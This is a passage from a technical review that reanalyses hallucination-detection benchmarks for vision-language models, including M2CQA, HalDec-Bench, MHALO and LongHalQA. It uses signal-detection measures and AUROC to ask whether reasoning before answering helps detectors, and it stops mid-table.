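| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.93 / 0.81 / **0.30** | 0.92 / 0.83 / **0.27** | 0.90 / 0.86 / **0.23** |
| | Fanar-Oryx | 0.74 / 0.92 / **0.14** | 0.64 / 0.95 / **0.11** | 0.77 / 0.78 / **0.34** |
| | AIN | 0.95 / 0.60 / **0.55** | 0.92 / 0.77 / **0.35** | 0.71 / 0.54 / **0.66** |
| Dialects | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.88 / 0.90 / **0.17** | 0.85 / 0.92 / **0.14** | 0.87 / 0.90 / **0.17** |
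| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.93 / 0.79 / **0.32** | 0.93 / 0.81 / **0.31** | 0.91 / 0.85 / **0.24** |
| | Fanar-Oryx | 0.71 / 0.92 / **0.15** | 0.59 / 0.95 / **0.11** | 0.76 / 0.74 / **0.39** |
| | AIN | 0.97 / 0.38 / **0.79** | 0.91 / 0.72 / **0.43** | 0.65 / 0.58 / **0.63** |

With 9,990 images, the sampling error on each accuracy is about one percentage point or less. But the published figures have only two decimals, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could come mostly from rounding.

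The answer-first prompt lowered CFHR in 11 of the 12 rows and left it unchanged in the other. The largest drop was AIN's in the dialects, from 0.79 to 0.43. But the models also accepted fewer true statements, or at best the same number, and CFHR doesn't penalise them for that. The share of images that a model gets fully right, A × (1 − CFHR), does. In percent, for the direct, answer-first and reason-first prompts in that order:

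| Model | English | Standard Arabic | Dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84 / 84 / 82 | 76 / 76 / 73 | 73 / 73 / 72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76 / 75 / 77 | 65 / 67 / 69 | 63 / 64 / 69 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 83 / 83 / 79 | 64 / 57 / 51 | 60 / 53 / 46 |
| AIN | 80 / 78 / 64 | 43 / 60 / 24 | 20 / 52 / 24 |

By this measure, answering first greatly improved results only for AIN in Arabic. It made no difference for Qwen3-VL. Fanar did about seven points worse in both kinds of Arabic even though its CFHR fell, so choosing its prompt by CFHR would mean choosing the wrong one.

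Whether reasoning first increases hallucination depends on the model. Compared with answering first, it raised CFHR from 0.35 to 0.66 for AIN in Standard Arabic and from 0.11 to 0.34 for Fanar. For Gemma, it lowered CFHR in all three rows, most in the dialects (0.31 to 0.24), and gave the highest share of fully correct images in each row. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that reasoning first "consistently" increases hallucination.

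Reasoning first raised CFHR in 9 of 12 rows compared with the answer-first prompt. Compared with the direct prompt, it raised CFHR in 7 rows, lowered it in 4 and left it unchanged in 1. For AIN in the dialects, for example, CFHR was 0.79 with the direct prompt and 0.63 with reasoning first. So part of the apparent harm from reasoning comes from comparing it with the answer-first prompt, which makes models reject more statements of every kind.

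Mousi and colleagues also tested smaller versions of Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B and 8B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 12B). Larger models generally had a lower CFHR with every prompt, although Gemma's gains levelled off at middle sizes. Reasoning before answering increased CFHR most in the smaller models.

### Separating threshold from discrimination

As *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out, a model may hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it accepts claims on too little evidence. Either can cause a high CFHR. A prompt might fix the second problem by raising the model's threshold for accepting claims, without making the model any better at judging images.

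Mousi and colleagues don't calculate d′, the signal-detection measure of discrimination, but it can be calculated from their accuracies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies d′ to when language models should act, describes it as the distance between the two distributions of evidence in units of their spread. With the direct prompt in Standard Arabic, AIN accepted 0.95 of the true statements and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 of the false ones. Since z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is the first minus the second, or 1.90 when calculated from unrounded values. The threshold c is −½ × (1.64 − 0.25) = −0.70, a strong bias towards answering "true".

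The table gives d′ for every row, with c in brackets. A positive c means that the model leans towards "false".

| Language | Model | Direct | Answer-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.03 (+0.04) | 2.99 (+0.15) | 2.95 (0.00) |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 2.73 (−0.19) | 2.63 (−0.09) | 2.69 (−0.06) |
| | Fanar-Oryx | 3.03 (−0.04) | 3.03 (−0.04) | 2.75 (+0.03) |
| | AIN | 2.82 (−0.07) | 2.65 (+0.15) | 2.03 (−0.02) |
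| Standard Arabic | Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.52 (+0.08) | 2.51 (+0.22) | 2.42 (+0.13) |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 2.35 (−0.30) | 2.36 (−0.23) | 2.36 (−0.10) |
| | Fanar-Oryx | 2.05 (+0.38) | 2.00 (+0.64) | 1.51 (+0.02) |
| | AIN | 1.90 (−0.70) | 2.14 (−0.33) | 0.65 (−0.23) |
| Dialects | Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.46 (+0.05) | 2.44 (+0.18) | 2.41 (+0.08) |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 2.28 (−0.33) | 2.35 (−0.30) | 2.38 (−0.15) |
| | Fanar-Oryx | 1.96 (+0.43) | 1.87 (+0.71) | 1.35 (−0.03) |
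| | AIN | 1.58 (−1.09) | 1.92 (−0.38) | 0.59 (−0.09) |

In Standard Arabic, Gemma distinguishes true statements from false ones about equally well with all three prompts (d′ stays at about 2.36). Its CFHR falls from 0.30 to 0.23 only because it rejects more statements overall, both true and false.

The answer-first prompt has a similar effect on most of the other models. It raises c in every row except Fanar's in English, and changes d′ by 0.10 or less for Qwen3-VL, Gemma and Fanar. d′ rises clearly only for AIN in Arabic, by 0.25 in Standard Arabic and 0.35 in the dialects.

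Reasoning before answering barely lowers Qwen3-VL's discrimination (d′) and lowers Fanar's by about 0.5 in Arabic. AIN's falls from 2.14 to 0.65 in Standard Arabic. On the scale in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, a d′ of 0.5 is "weak" and corresponds to 60% accuracy on balanced data, while a d′ of 3 is near the ceiling, at 93%.

Thresholds also moved closer to neutral when the models reasoned first. With the direct prompt, c ranges from −1.09 to +0.43, but with the reason-first prompt it stays within ±0.23. Models that had leaned towards "true" became stricter, and Fanar, which had leaned towards "false" in Arabic, became more lenient. Perhaps working through a statement replaces the model's default answer. If so, whether reasoning raises or lowers CFHR would depend on which answer the model favoured by default.

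### How far to trust these figures

The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width and a single threshold for all statements, although a model may be stricter about landmarks than about food. Because the published accuracies are rounded, each d′ could be off by 0.03 to 0.09, with the largest errors where accuracy is highest, so small differences in the English rows mean very little.

AIN's fall is evident even without assuming bell curves. In Standard Arabic, AIN accepted 92% of true statements and 23% of false ones with the answer-first prompt, but 71% and 46% with the reason-first prompt. A change of threshold alone would move both shares in the same direction, so something other than the threshold changed.

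The evidence from Fanar is a little weaker, because it accepted more of both the true and the false statements. In Standard Arabic, the share of false statements it accepted rose from 8% with the direct prompt to 22%, while the share of true ones rose by only three percentage points. A threshold shift could cause this only if the curves had very different widths.

The cause may be output format rather than bad judgment. If the scoring treated outputs in the wrong format as errors, unreadable answers would have lowered accuracy on both true and false statements, just as a worse ability to tell them apart would. They would also have raised CFHR, because an unreadable verdict on a false statement would count as a failure to reject it.

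If 25% of AIN's reason-first outputs in Standard Arabic were unreadable and counted as errors, its accuracy on the readable ones would be 0.71/0.75 = 0.95 for true statements and 0.54/0.75 = 0.72 for false ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.2, as good as with the answer-first prompt. If about 8% of Fanar's outputs were unreadable, that would account for its whole loss.

These percentages are hypothetical but plausible, since small InternVL2 models probably had the same trouble on CCHall. CFHR increases most in small models, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that small models reason badly. Counting the unreadable outputs for each prompt would help to separate the two. Without that count, AIN's 0.65 is good evidence that the reason-first prompt makes AIN a poor detector in practice, but weak evidence that reasoning impairs its judgment.

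### Does answering first "anchor" the model?

Mousi and colleagues suggest that answering first may "anchor" a model to the image, and that reasoning first lets it bring in cultural associations or extra conditions that the image doesn't support.

Direct and answer-first prompts both make the model commit immediately, so early commitment can't explain why AIN's CFHR differs between them by 0.20 in Standard Arabic and 0.36 in the dialects. The evidence is written after the verdict and can't affect it, so the difference must come from the request for evidence. The thresholds suggest that asking a model to justify its answer afterward makes it less likely to answer "true", but it is unclear why that should also improve AIN's discrimination.

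The idea of extra conditions fits Fanar's results poorly. A detector that adds conditions should reject more statements, including false ones, so its CFHR should fall. This describes Gemma well, the exception to the paper's claim, but Fanar accepted far more false statements when it reasoned first.

The paper's main example doesn't show a rise in CFHR either. It pairs a photograph of chicken biryani with the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cuisine and visible in the dish, which the answer key labels true. With the answer-first prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "true". With the reason-first prompt, it identified the star anise in the dish but answered "false" on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking.

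The model wrongly rejected a true statement here, at least according to the answer key. CFHR doesn't count such errors, because it excludes an image if the model rejects the true statement about it. The example is also not typical of Qwen3-VL-32B, which overall accepted slightly more true statements when it reasoned first than when it answered first, in English and in both kinds of Arabic.

It isn't clear that the model was wrong. Mousi and colleagues call the point about regional cooking an extraneous condition, but it is half of the claim. They instructed their human annotators to mark an answer as incorrect if it relies on external knowledge, and a photograph of a biryani can't show what is common in Middle Eastern cuisine.

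In the other two printed examples, the model also rejected true statements. One statement is that colourful hanging lanterns are the most prominent decoration in a ceiling area. After reasoning, the model decided that the ornate wooden ceiling was more prominent, which is a matter of opinion. In the other example, a doll holds a metallic pitcher and an orange item, and the model took the orange item for the pitcher's handle or lid. This looks like a real mistake, and the reasoning did not correct it. The model described a single object and concluded that a statement about two objects must be false.

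Together the examples suggest that reasoning makes Qwen3-VL check the exact wording of a statement more closely. This can lower a detector's score on a benchmark with loosely worded statements.

### Disputed labels and machine translation

GPT-4.1 wrote both the questions and the answer key. Professionals fluent in Arabic and English checked only 1,321 samples, with two annotators judging each one. They agreed almost perfectly that the questions required the image, but much less on whether the answers were correct. Agreement was measured with AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For answer correctness, one version of the paper gives an average AC1 of 0.56, and another gives 0.74, with the two annotators choosing the same label 77.5% of the time.

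Qwen3-VL-32B matched the key on 93% to 94% of the English statements. The annotators could also choose "unsure", which makes agreement harder, but it's still odd for a model to match the key more often than two people agree with each other. One possible reason is that Qwen3-VL partly shares GPT-4.1's way of describing images. Errors in the key affect all three prompts, so they mostly cancel out in comparisons between prompts. They don't cancel out if one prompt makes the model more likely to detect a flaw in the statement, as seems to have happened with the star anise.

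Translation is more of a problem for comparisons between languages. Arabic speakers rated 100 translated questions per variety on a scale from 0 to 5, and the averages were 4.66 for Standard Arabic, 4.41 for Egyptian and 4.36 for Levantine. They rated more than 87% of the translations as good or excellent. But they didn't rate the answer options, which contain the details that make a statement true or false.

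One of the printed prompts shows how this can go wrong. The English statement, which the answer key marks as false, says that the most prominent feature of a mosque is a tall minaret. The Egyptian version keeps that meaning, but the Levantine version says only that the mosque in the picture has a tall minaret. If the mosque does have one, the Levantine statement is true, and a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong.

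The two dialects gave similar results, so neither alone accounts for the averages. AIN's CFHR with the direct prompt was 0.81 in Egyptian and 0.76 in Levantine, and it fell to 0.47 and 0.39 with the answer-first prompt. For both Qwen3-VL and Gemma, CFHR differed by no more than 0.01 between the dialects on any prompt.

### Why detection is harder in Arabic

All four models discriminated less well in Arabic than in English, consistent with the lower accuracy Zhang and colleagues found for low-resource languages on CCHall. With the direct prompt, Gemma's d′ dropped from 2.73 in English to 2.35 in Standard Arabic, and Qwen3-VL's from 3.03 to 2.52. Surprisingly, the two Arabic-focused models lost the most, with AIN dropping from 2.82 to 1.90 and Fanar from 3.03 to 2.05. These larger drops don't show that Arabic training made the models worse, because a fair test would compare each model with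 its own base. AIN came out before Qwen3-VL, so its base is an older Qwen model.

Fanar and AIN lost a similar amount of discrimination in Arabic, but CFHR shows almost none of Fanar's loss. Fanar's CFHR rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, because the model became much stricter and rejected a quarter of the true statements. AIN became more lenient, and its CFHR rose from 0.14 to 0.55.

Some of the loss may occur because models pay less attention to the relevant part of an image when the question isn't in English. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIM*, translated POPE's questions and measured attention, the weights a model gives to each part of its input. They calculated how much of LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image fell inside the outline of the object in question. The language of the question made almost no difference in the first ten layers, but in the middle layers, attention to the relevant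 region was about 32% lower for non-English questions.

Ye and colleagues then tried to correct this by asking the model what was in an image, in English and in another language, and recording the average difference in the output of selected attention components. Adding that difference back while the model answered non-English questions raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on the "popular" version of POPE from 73.7% to 85.2%, close to its 87.4% in English. An intervention is better evidence of a cause than a correlation, but the added signal carries information about the text as well as the image, so the improvement doesn't prove that attention to the wrong region was the problem. The gap between English and other languages was also smaller in a newer model, LLaVA-NeXT, which averaged 83.5% without correction.

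They tested Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Portuguese, Bulgarian, Hindi and German, but not Arabic, and asked only for yes/no answers. Their results may help explain why every model in M2CQA does worse in Arabic, but don't bear directly on why the order of answer and reasoning matters.

The Spanish results suggest that language can also shift the threshold. LLaVA-1.5 scored 63.0%, 62.9% and 62.9% in Spanish on the random, popular and adversarial versions of POPE, which differ only in how hard the absent objects are to rule out. In English, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2% as the objects became harder. Its Spanish accuracy should also have fallen somewhat if its answers had depended on the evidence. A flat score of about 63% would fit a model that answered "no" for nearly all the absent objects, however plausible, and for about three quarters of the objects that were present. With the correction,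 accuracy in Spanish rose to 87.3%, 87.5% and 83.3%, and the adversarial version was the hardest, as in English.

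## HalDec-Bench: scoring captions with and without prior reasoning

The verdicts in M2CQA are only "true" or "false", so separating a detector's threshold from its ability to discriminate requires a formula that assumes normal distributions. HalDec-Bench, which Saito and colleagues released in March 2026, makes this easier because the detector scores each sentence from 0 to 100 and the paper reports AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. Reasoning before scoring usually helped Llama-4. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gains and losses on VLM-written captions cancelled out exactly.

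### Natural mistakes

Ten VLMs described images from MSCOCO and from CC12M, a large collection of web images, and human annotators labelled every sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. This produced about 93,000 usable sentences. Another 11,000 come from descriptions of imaginary scenes written by GPT-4o-mini. One of five image generators made a picture from each description, and the annotators marked the sentences that didn't match the picture.

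Error rates vary a lot between models. Annotators found mistakes in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 26.6% of those by ShareGPT, a small captioning model from 2023. Stable Diffusion 3.5 failed to draw what was described in 66% of the sentences it was given.

Mistakes that VLMs make naturally are harder to detect than planted ones. GPT-5-mini reached an AUROC of 94.6% on FOIL, an older dataset with false captions generated by rule, but only 69.7% on GPT-4o's captions. CCHall's swapped nouns may be similarly easy to detect.

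When Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentences, they agreed with 97% of the labels. The other 3% could matter for strong captioners, whose sentences are rarely false. If 3% of labels were wrong at random, over 40% of the GPT-5 sentences marked "incorrect" would really be correct, and a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 78%. Under the same assumption, no detector could score above about 83% on CogVLM's captions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.4%, so the errors can't be that evenly spread. The team also reviewed "incorrect" labels more strictly than "correct" ones, so most of the wrong labels are probably missed hallucinations, which lower AUROC much less.

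### How well the detectors did

The table gives the AUROC in percent for seven of the 21 detectors. The rows show which model wrote the captions.

| Captions by | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5-mini (2025) | Llama-4 400B (2025) | Llama-4 109B (2025) | Qwen3-VL 235B (2025) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 85.2 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 86.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
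| Qwen2 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| CogVLM | 87.4 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama-4 | 83.0 | 78.4 | 73.0 | 64.7 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 72.3 | 69.7 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.2 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.8 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| **Average** | **79.8** | **77.9** | **73.4** | **72.1** | **70.6** | **68.8** | **65.9** |

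Stronger captioners make subtler mistakes, and no detector got above 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Those captions contain only about 190 incorrect sentences, and GPT-5's about 145, so each score in those two rows has a sampling error of roughly 4 points either way. The scores for the other captioners are based on 600 to 4,700 incorrect sentences, so they are much more precise.

Even a mediocre AUROC can be useful for cleaning data. Llama-4 (109B) has an AUROC of 67.8% on GPT-4o's captions. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of caption sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, the share with mistakes fell from 8.2% to 5.0%.

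### The same request in two orders

The standard, answer-first prompt ends with "Please first output the correctness points before explaining the reason for the score." The chain-of-thought prompt has the same wording up to that point, but asks for the two or three sentences of explanation before the score. The experiment has no direct prompt, which would ask only for a score, so it can't show whether reasoning works better than giving a score alone.

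Saito and colleagues ran both prompts on two models from 2025, Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-4.1-mini. Neither is a reasoning model, so with the standard prompt they give the score before any reasoning. With the same prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would reason before writing anything the user sees.

The results, again as AUROC in percent:

| Source of the captions or images | Llama-4, score first | Llama-4, reason first | GPT-4.1-mini, score first | GPT-4.1-mini, reason first |
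|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 80.7 | 80.6 (−0.1) | 77.8 | 79.0 (+1.2) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 78.6 | 80.8 (+2.2) | 75.8 | 76.2 (+0.4) |
| Qwen2 | 77.6 | 80.0 (+2.4) | 74.4 | 75.0 (+0.6) |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 71.1 (+3.6) | 65.8 | 63.4 (−2.4) |
| CogVLM | 77.2 | 80.1 (+2.9) | 69.2 | 71.6 (+2.4) |
| Llama-4 | 59.9 | 62.4 (+2.5) | 66.0 | 63.8 (−2.2) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (images) | 81.1 | 80.8 (−0.3) | 68.7 | 73.2 (+4.5) |
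| GPT-Image-1 (images) | 64.7 | 65.1 (+0.4) | 56.1 | 56.2 (+0.1) |

The paper gives no error bars. If the sentences are independent and the two prompts' errors are uncorrelated, a change must exceed about 1 point on ShareGPT's and LLaVA-NeXT's captions to be distinguishable from sampling error. The threshold is 2 to 2.5 points for GPT-4o's and CogVLM's captions and about 3 for the generated images. The true thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because several sentences describe each image. Scores also vary a little within the paper. Llama-4 scores 78.2% on Qwen2's captions in the main results and 77.6% here, although the prompt should be the same.

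Llama-4's gains on five of the six captioners are large enough to take seriously. GPT-4.1-mini's results are harder to interpret. Its 4.5-point gain on Stable Diffusion images looks real, but its losses on GPT-4o's and Llama-4's captions are borderline, especially the loss on GPT-4o's.

The difficulty of the captions can't fully explain why reasoning lowers accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy on the two most capable captioners of the six, which might mean that short reasoning fails when the mistakes are subtle, but Llama-4 had its largest gain on GPT-4o's captions. Two detectors are too few to tell which property of a model decides whether reasoning helps.

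The gains are also modest. If the evidence for true and false statements follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ = √2 × z(AUROC). Llama-4's largest AUROC gain, from 67.5% to 71.1%, then raises d′ from 0.64 to 0.79. In M2CQA, the same change of order lowered AIN's d′ in Standard Arabic by about 1.5, although unreadable answers may account for much of that drop.

### Can a moved threshold raise AUROC?

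AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the statements. If a new prompt lowered every score from the market detector by 15 points, accuracy at a fixed threshold could change a lot, but AUROC would stay at 81%. A prompt can raise AUROC only by moving some true statements above false ones.

The argument works only if the scores are fine enough to show the ranking, but Llama-4's scores for GPT-4o's captions cluster near 0 and 100. Suppose the market detector rounded every score of 60 or more up to 100 and the rest down to 0. Its AUROC would drop to 75%, because AUROC counts a tie as half a win. If the detector's internal cut-off were higher, so that only the woman behind the stall, which has the highest score, got 100, its AUROC would be 62.5%, even though the evidence is the same.

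When a detector gives only two scores, its AUROC equals the average of its accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones, which depends on the cut-off. So when a prompt raises the AUROC of a model with clustered scores, part of the gain could come from a better-placed cut-off or a wider spread of scores. AUROC still protects against such effects much better than plain accuracy does. A detector that becomes more willing to answer "false" does not gain AUROC if it rejects true and false statements equally often, however unbalanced the data.

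### Averaging several lines of reasoning

Saito and colleagues also ran the reason-first prompt on Llama-4 (109B) several times per sentence and averaged the scores. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1.5 so that the explanations would differ.

| Source of the captions or images | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 80.6 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
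| LLaVA-NeXT | 80.8 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| CogVLM | 80.1 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| Llama-4 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (images) | 80.8 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 (images) | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.4 |

Averaging over five runs added a mean of 2.2 points and averaging over ten added 2.7, so most of the benefit came from the first five. Averaging helped on every row, including the two where a single line of reasoning made Llama-4 slightly worse. It also helped more than reasoning itself, which added 1.7 points on average.

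Averaging might help even without reasoning, but the paper reports no control runs that average repeated scores from the standard prompt. Averaging breaks ties between sentences that would otherwise all get 95 or 100, and this alone can raise AUROC.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that reasoning may not be necessary. Averaging the scores of the 109B and 400B versions of Llama-4 gave 84.6% on ShareGPT's captions, 82.9% on Qwen2's and 74.0% on GPT-4o's. This is about as good as using ten lines of reasoning from the smaller model, but takes two scores per sentence instead of ten. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger model is slightly better to begin with, but averaging two models is worth trying before generating ten explanations.

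### Unreadable scores and earlier sentences

Saito and colleagues give unreadable outputs a score of 50, which penalizes a detector less than counting them as errors would. If the detector's other scores are all close to 0 or 100, a true sentence with a 50 ranks above the false sentences it rejects and below those it accepts, much as the detector's typical score would on average. A few such cases then barely change the AUROC. They lower it more if the detector is lenient and gives most false sentences scores like 70, because a true sentence with a 50 then ranks below nearly all of them.

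The main results include only models that failed on fewer than 5% of sentences. At a 5% failure rate, a lenient detector might lose a point or two. Formatting failures are therefore a weak explanation for large differences on HalDec-Bench, though they could account for most of the apparent harm from reasoning in CCHall's smallest models. HalDec-Bench doesn't report failure rates for each prompt, so formatting failures could still explain some of its small changes.

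The detectors judge each sentence alone, which seems unfair for a sentence like "It has pointy ears". Saito and colleagues tried including all the earlier sentences of the caption in the prompt and asking only about the last. Scores on ShareGPT's and LLaVA-NeXT's captions changed little, by −0.7 to +1.1 points. On CogVLM's, Llama-4 dropped from 77.2% to 73.5% and GPT-5-mini from 81.1% to 79.5%. Llama-4 produced more unreadable outputs with the longer prompt, but GPT-5-mini produced none, so they can't explain its drop. Perhaps the extra sentences distract the model from the one it has to check.

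### Leniency towards a model's own captions

GPT-4o, like Llama-4, does badly on its own captions. It scores 58.2% on them, while Qwen2.5-VL (32B), which has almost the same overall average, scores 66.1%. GPT-4o also gives its own false sentences higher scores than Llama-4's false ones, and barely distinguishes them from its own true sentences. To test this further, Saito and colleagues had another 500 captions each by Gemma 3 (27B) and Qwen2.5-VL annotated, and found an even stronger tendency in those two models.

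Gemini 3 Pro scores 54.2% on its own captions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the median score of all 21 detectors on those captions is the same. Still, Gemini 3 Pro leads on six of the other seven captioners, so it should have beaten the median on its own captions.

One possible cause is that the model favors its own style of writing. Another is that it repeats its visual mistakes. A VLM that mistakes a grey cat for a black one when writing the caption will probably do so again when checking it. Rewording the caption would help only with the style preference.

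Saito and colleagues found some evidence that wording matters. They measured the probability Llama-4 (400B) assigned to each sentence when paired with a random image, and false sentences scored higher than true ones. Hallucinations often mention things one would expect to read, such as a laptop on a desk. But the same model detects mistakes by ShareGPT and LLaVA-NeXT well, so it can't be relying on plausibility alone.

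Reasoning before scoring doesn't remove the problem. It raised Llama-4's score on its own captions by 2.5 points, to 62.4%, and helped about as much on other models' captions. Keeping the standard prompt but switching the detector to GPT-5-mini raised the score on Llama-4's captions by 13.1 points.

### First sentences, counts and directions

GPT-4o and Llama-4 also give higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether they are true or false, even though the models receive no information about a sentence's position. Opening sentences tend to be general ("The image shows a street market"), and Llama-4 assigns them higher probability than later ones. The higher scores are partly justified, because first sentences contain fewer mistakes and most errors come in the second to fourth. But they also make the detector more likely to miss a false opening sentence, which misdescribes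 the whole scene.

Detectors were most likely to miss false statements about direction (which way a person or animal is facing) and number. In the market caption, they would be more likely to miss the third melon than the laptop. Step-by-step reasoning might help most with counting, since the model could list the melons one at a time. Saito and colleagues don't break down the effect of reasoning by type of error, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

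### Locating the false words: MHALO

A score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words are wrong. In *MHALO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked detectors to copy out a response and tag the false parts. About half of the benchmark's 2,155 responses are captions and answers about ordinary images, mostly with mistakes that VLMs made and people marked. The rest are mainly solutions to mathematical problems, with errors that GPT-4o inserted.

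They did compare prompts, and these differ more sharply than the ones in HalDec-Bench. Under the direct prompt, the model must return the tagged text without any analysis. Under the reason-first prompt, "Analyze-then-Judge", it must describe the image, compare it with the response and explain the discrepancies before adding the tags.

The main metric, F1-IoU, counts a tagged span as correct if it shares at least half of its combined words with a span that the annotators marked:

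F1-IoU = 2M / (P + G),

where M is the number of matches, P the number of spans the detector tagged and G the number in the answer key. The market caption has four false spans: "Three", "a laptop", "black" and "on top of". Suppose a detector tags "Three melons", "laptop" and "a black cat is". The first two match, with one shared word out of two. The third shares one out of four and doesn't. The score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 57%, although the detector noticed three of the four mistakes.

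Cai and colleagues give these F1-IoU scores, in percent, for the direct and then the reason-first prompt:

| Responses | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V (answers and captions) | 30.6 → 35.7 | 28.7 → 28.1 | 29.7 → 33.0 |
| M-HalDetect (captions) | 32.9 → 30.3 | 20.6 → 25.2 | 19.6 → 21.1 |
| Geo170K (geometry) | 45.2 → 34.1 | 27.4 → 26.8 | 30.2 → 31.1 |
| MathV360K (mixed mathematics) | 45.1 → 58.3 | 37.8 → 35.6 | 50.8 → 54.3 |
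| MC (155 mixed responses) | 56.1 → 58.7 | 44.9 → 47.2 | 55.5 → 60.1 |
| **Average** | 39.6 → 40.6 | 29.7 → 30.1 | 34.2 → 36.7 |

Asking the models to reason before scoring raised all three averages, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on every set. The averages for GPT-4o and Claude hardly changed, though GPT-4o gained 13 points on one set of mathematical problems and lost 11 on the other. The paper's claim that this prompt is superior on nearly all subsets is therefore too strong. For Gemini, a prompt that simply listed the types of hallucination did slightly better on average, at 37.0%.

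Format problems can't explain GPT-4o's drop on geometry. Cai and colleagues score failed outputs as zero, but 98.8% of GPT-4o's outputs were valid with either prompt. Reasoning may not be the cause either, because GPT-4o's geometry score also fell to 36.4% with the prompt that listed the types of hallucination and to 27.7% with a prompt that included two worked examples. The direct prompt may just happen to suit this set, perhaps because it leads GPT-4o to tag spans of the right length.

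F1-IoU doesn't separate a detector's ability to discriminate from its threshold for tagging either, because tagging more spans changes both M and P. These detectors tag very readily. GPT-4o left only 13.5% of the responses with no mistakes untagged, and Claude left only 6.5%. The prompt probably encourages this, because it instructs the model to tag hallucinations and includes an example full of them.

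Locating errors remains difficult for newer models. On HalDec-Bench, Llama-4 (400B) did best of the four models tested, but only 24.2% of the spans it marked matched the annotators', even though the prompt said that the sentence contained an error. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retested four of MHALO's five sets with stricter versions of its metrics. It used a prompt that forbids analysis and didn't test one that asks for reasoning first. GPT-5 scored 40.2%, slightly below GPT-4o's 42.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash was the best general-purpose model at 48.6%. HalluScope's own eight-billion-parameter model, trained for the task, reached 57.6%.

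## LongHalQA and HALLUCINOGEN: two tests in which step-by-step prompts lost accuracy

HalDec-Bench gives the detector one sentence at a time, while *LongHalQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses whole descriptions and dialogues. A step-by-step prompt made most models worse at judging these longer texts. *HALLUCINOGEN* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2025) tests models with questions about objects that may not be in the picture, and all four models tested with step-by-step reasoning lost accuracy.

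The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated either prompt comparison on later models. The closest experiment, from October 2026, found that reasoning was harmful mainly when the question assumed the presence of an object that was not in the image. This may explain part of the HALLUCINOGEN result, but the LongHalQA losses probably have other causes.

### One error in 130 words

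LongHalQA has 6,485 questions about three kinds of text: sentences about a single object (14 words on average), descriptions of a whole image (130 words) and dialogues about an image (189 words). GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the texts, and 394 of its first 500 image descriptions contained at least one hallucination. GPT-4V, an object detector and human reviewers checked the texts for errors. GPT-4V then rewrote the faulty texts so that each false version contained a single error, and added an error to texts that had none.

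The detector answers in one of three ways:

- **Yes/no:** it says whether the text matches the image.
- **Multiple choice:** one option says that the text matches, and three say that it doesn't and give different reasons. The detector has to pick the right reason as well as the right verdict.
- **Completion:** it sees the start of a text and picks the one continuation out of four that has no error. After "A woman stands behind a market stall", the options might mention two melons, three melons, a laptop and a black cat.

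Qiu and colleagues treat the completion task as a test of how much a model hallucinates when it writes. They also had nine models continue the texts freely, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the completion task (rank correlation 0.93). But in the completion task a model picks one of four given sentences, which is closer to detection than to writing.

### Results with the modified prompt

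For the first two formats, the modified prompt includes "Please think step by step", followed by instructions to analyse the image's objects, colours, numbers and so on, and then to "carefully check each sentence in the text data". The completion prompt includes instructions to pay attention to the same kinds of detail and avoid hallucinations, but no instruction to reason.

The table gives accuracy in percent with the standard prompt and then with the modified one. "Long" means the average of descriptions and dialogues.

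| Model | Short, yes/no | Long, yes/no | Long, multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
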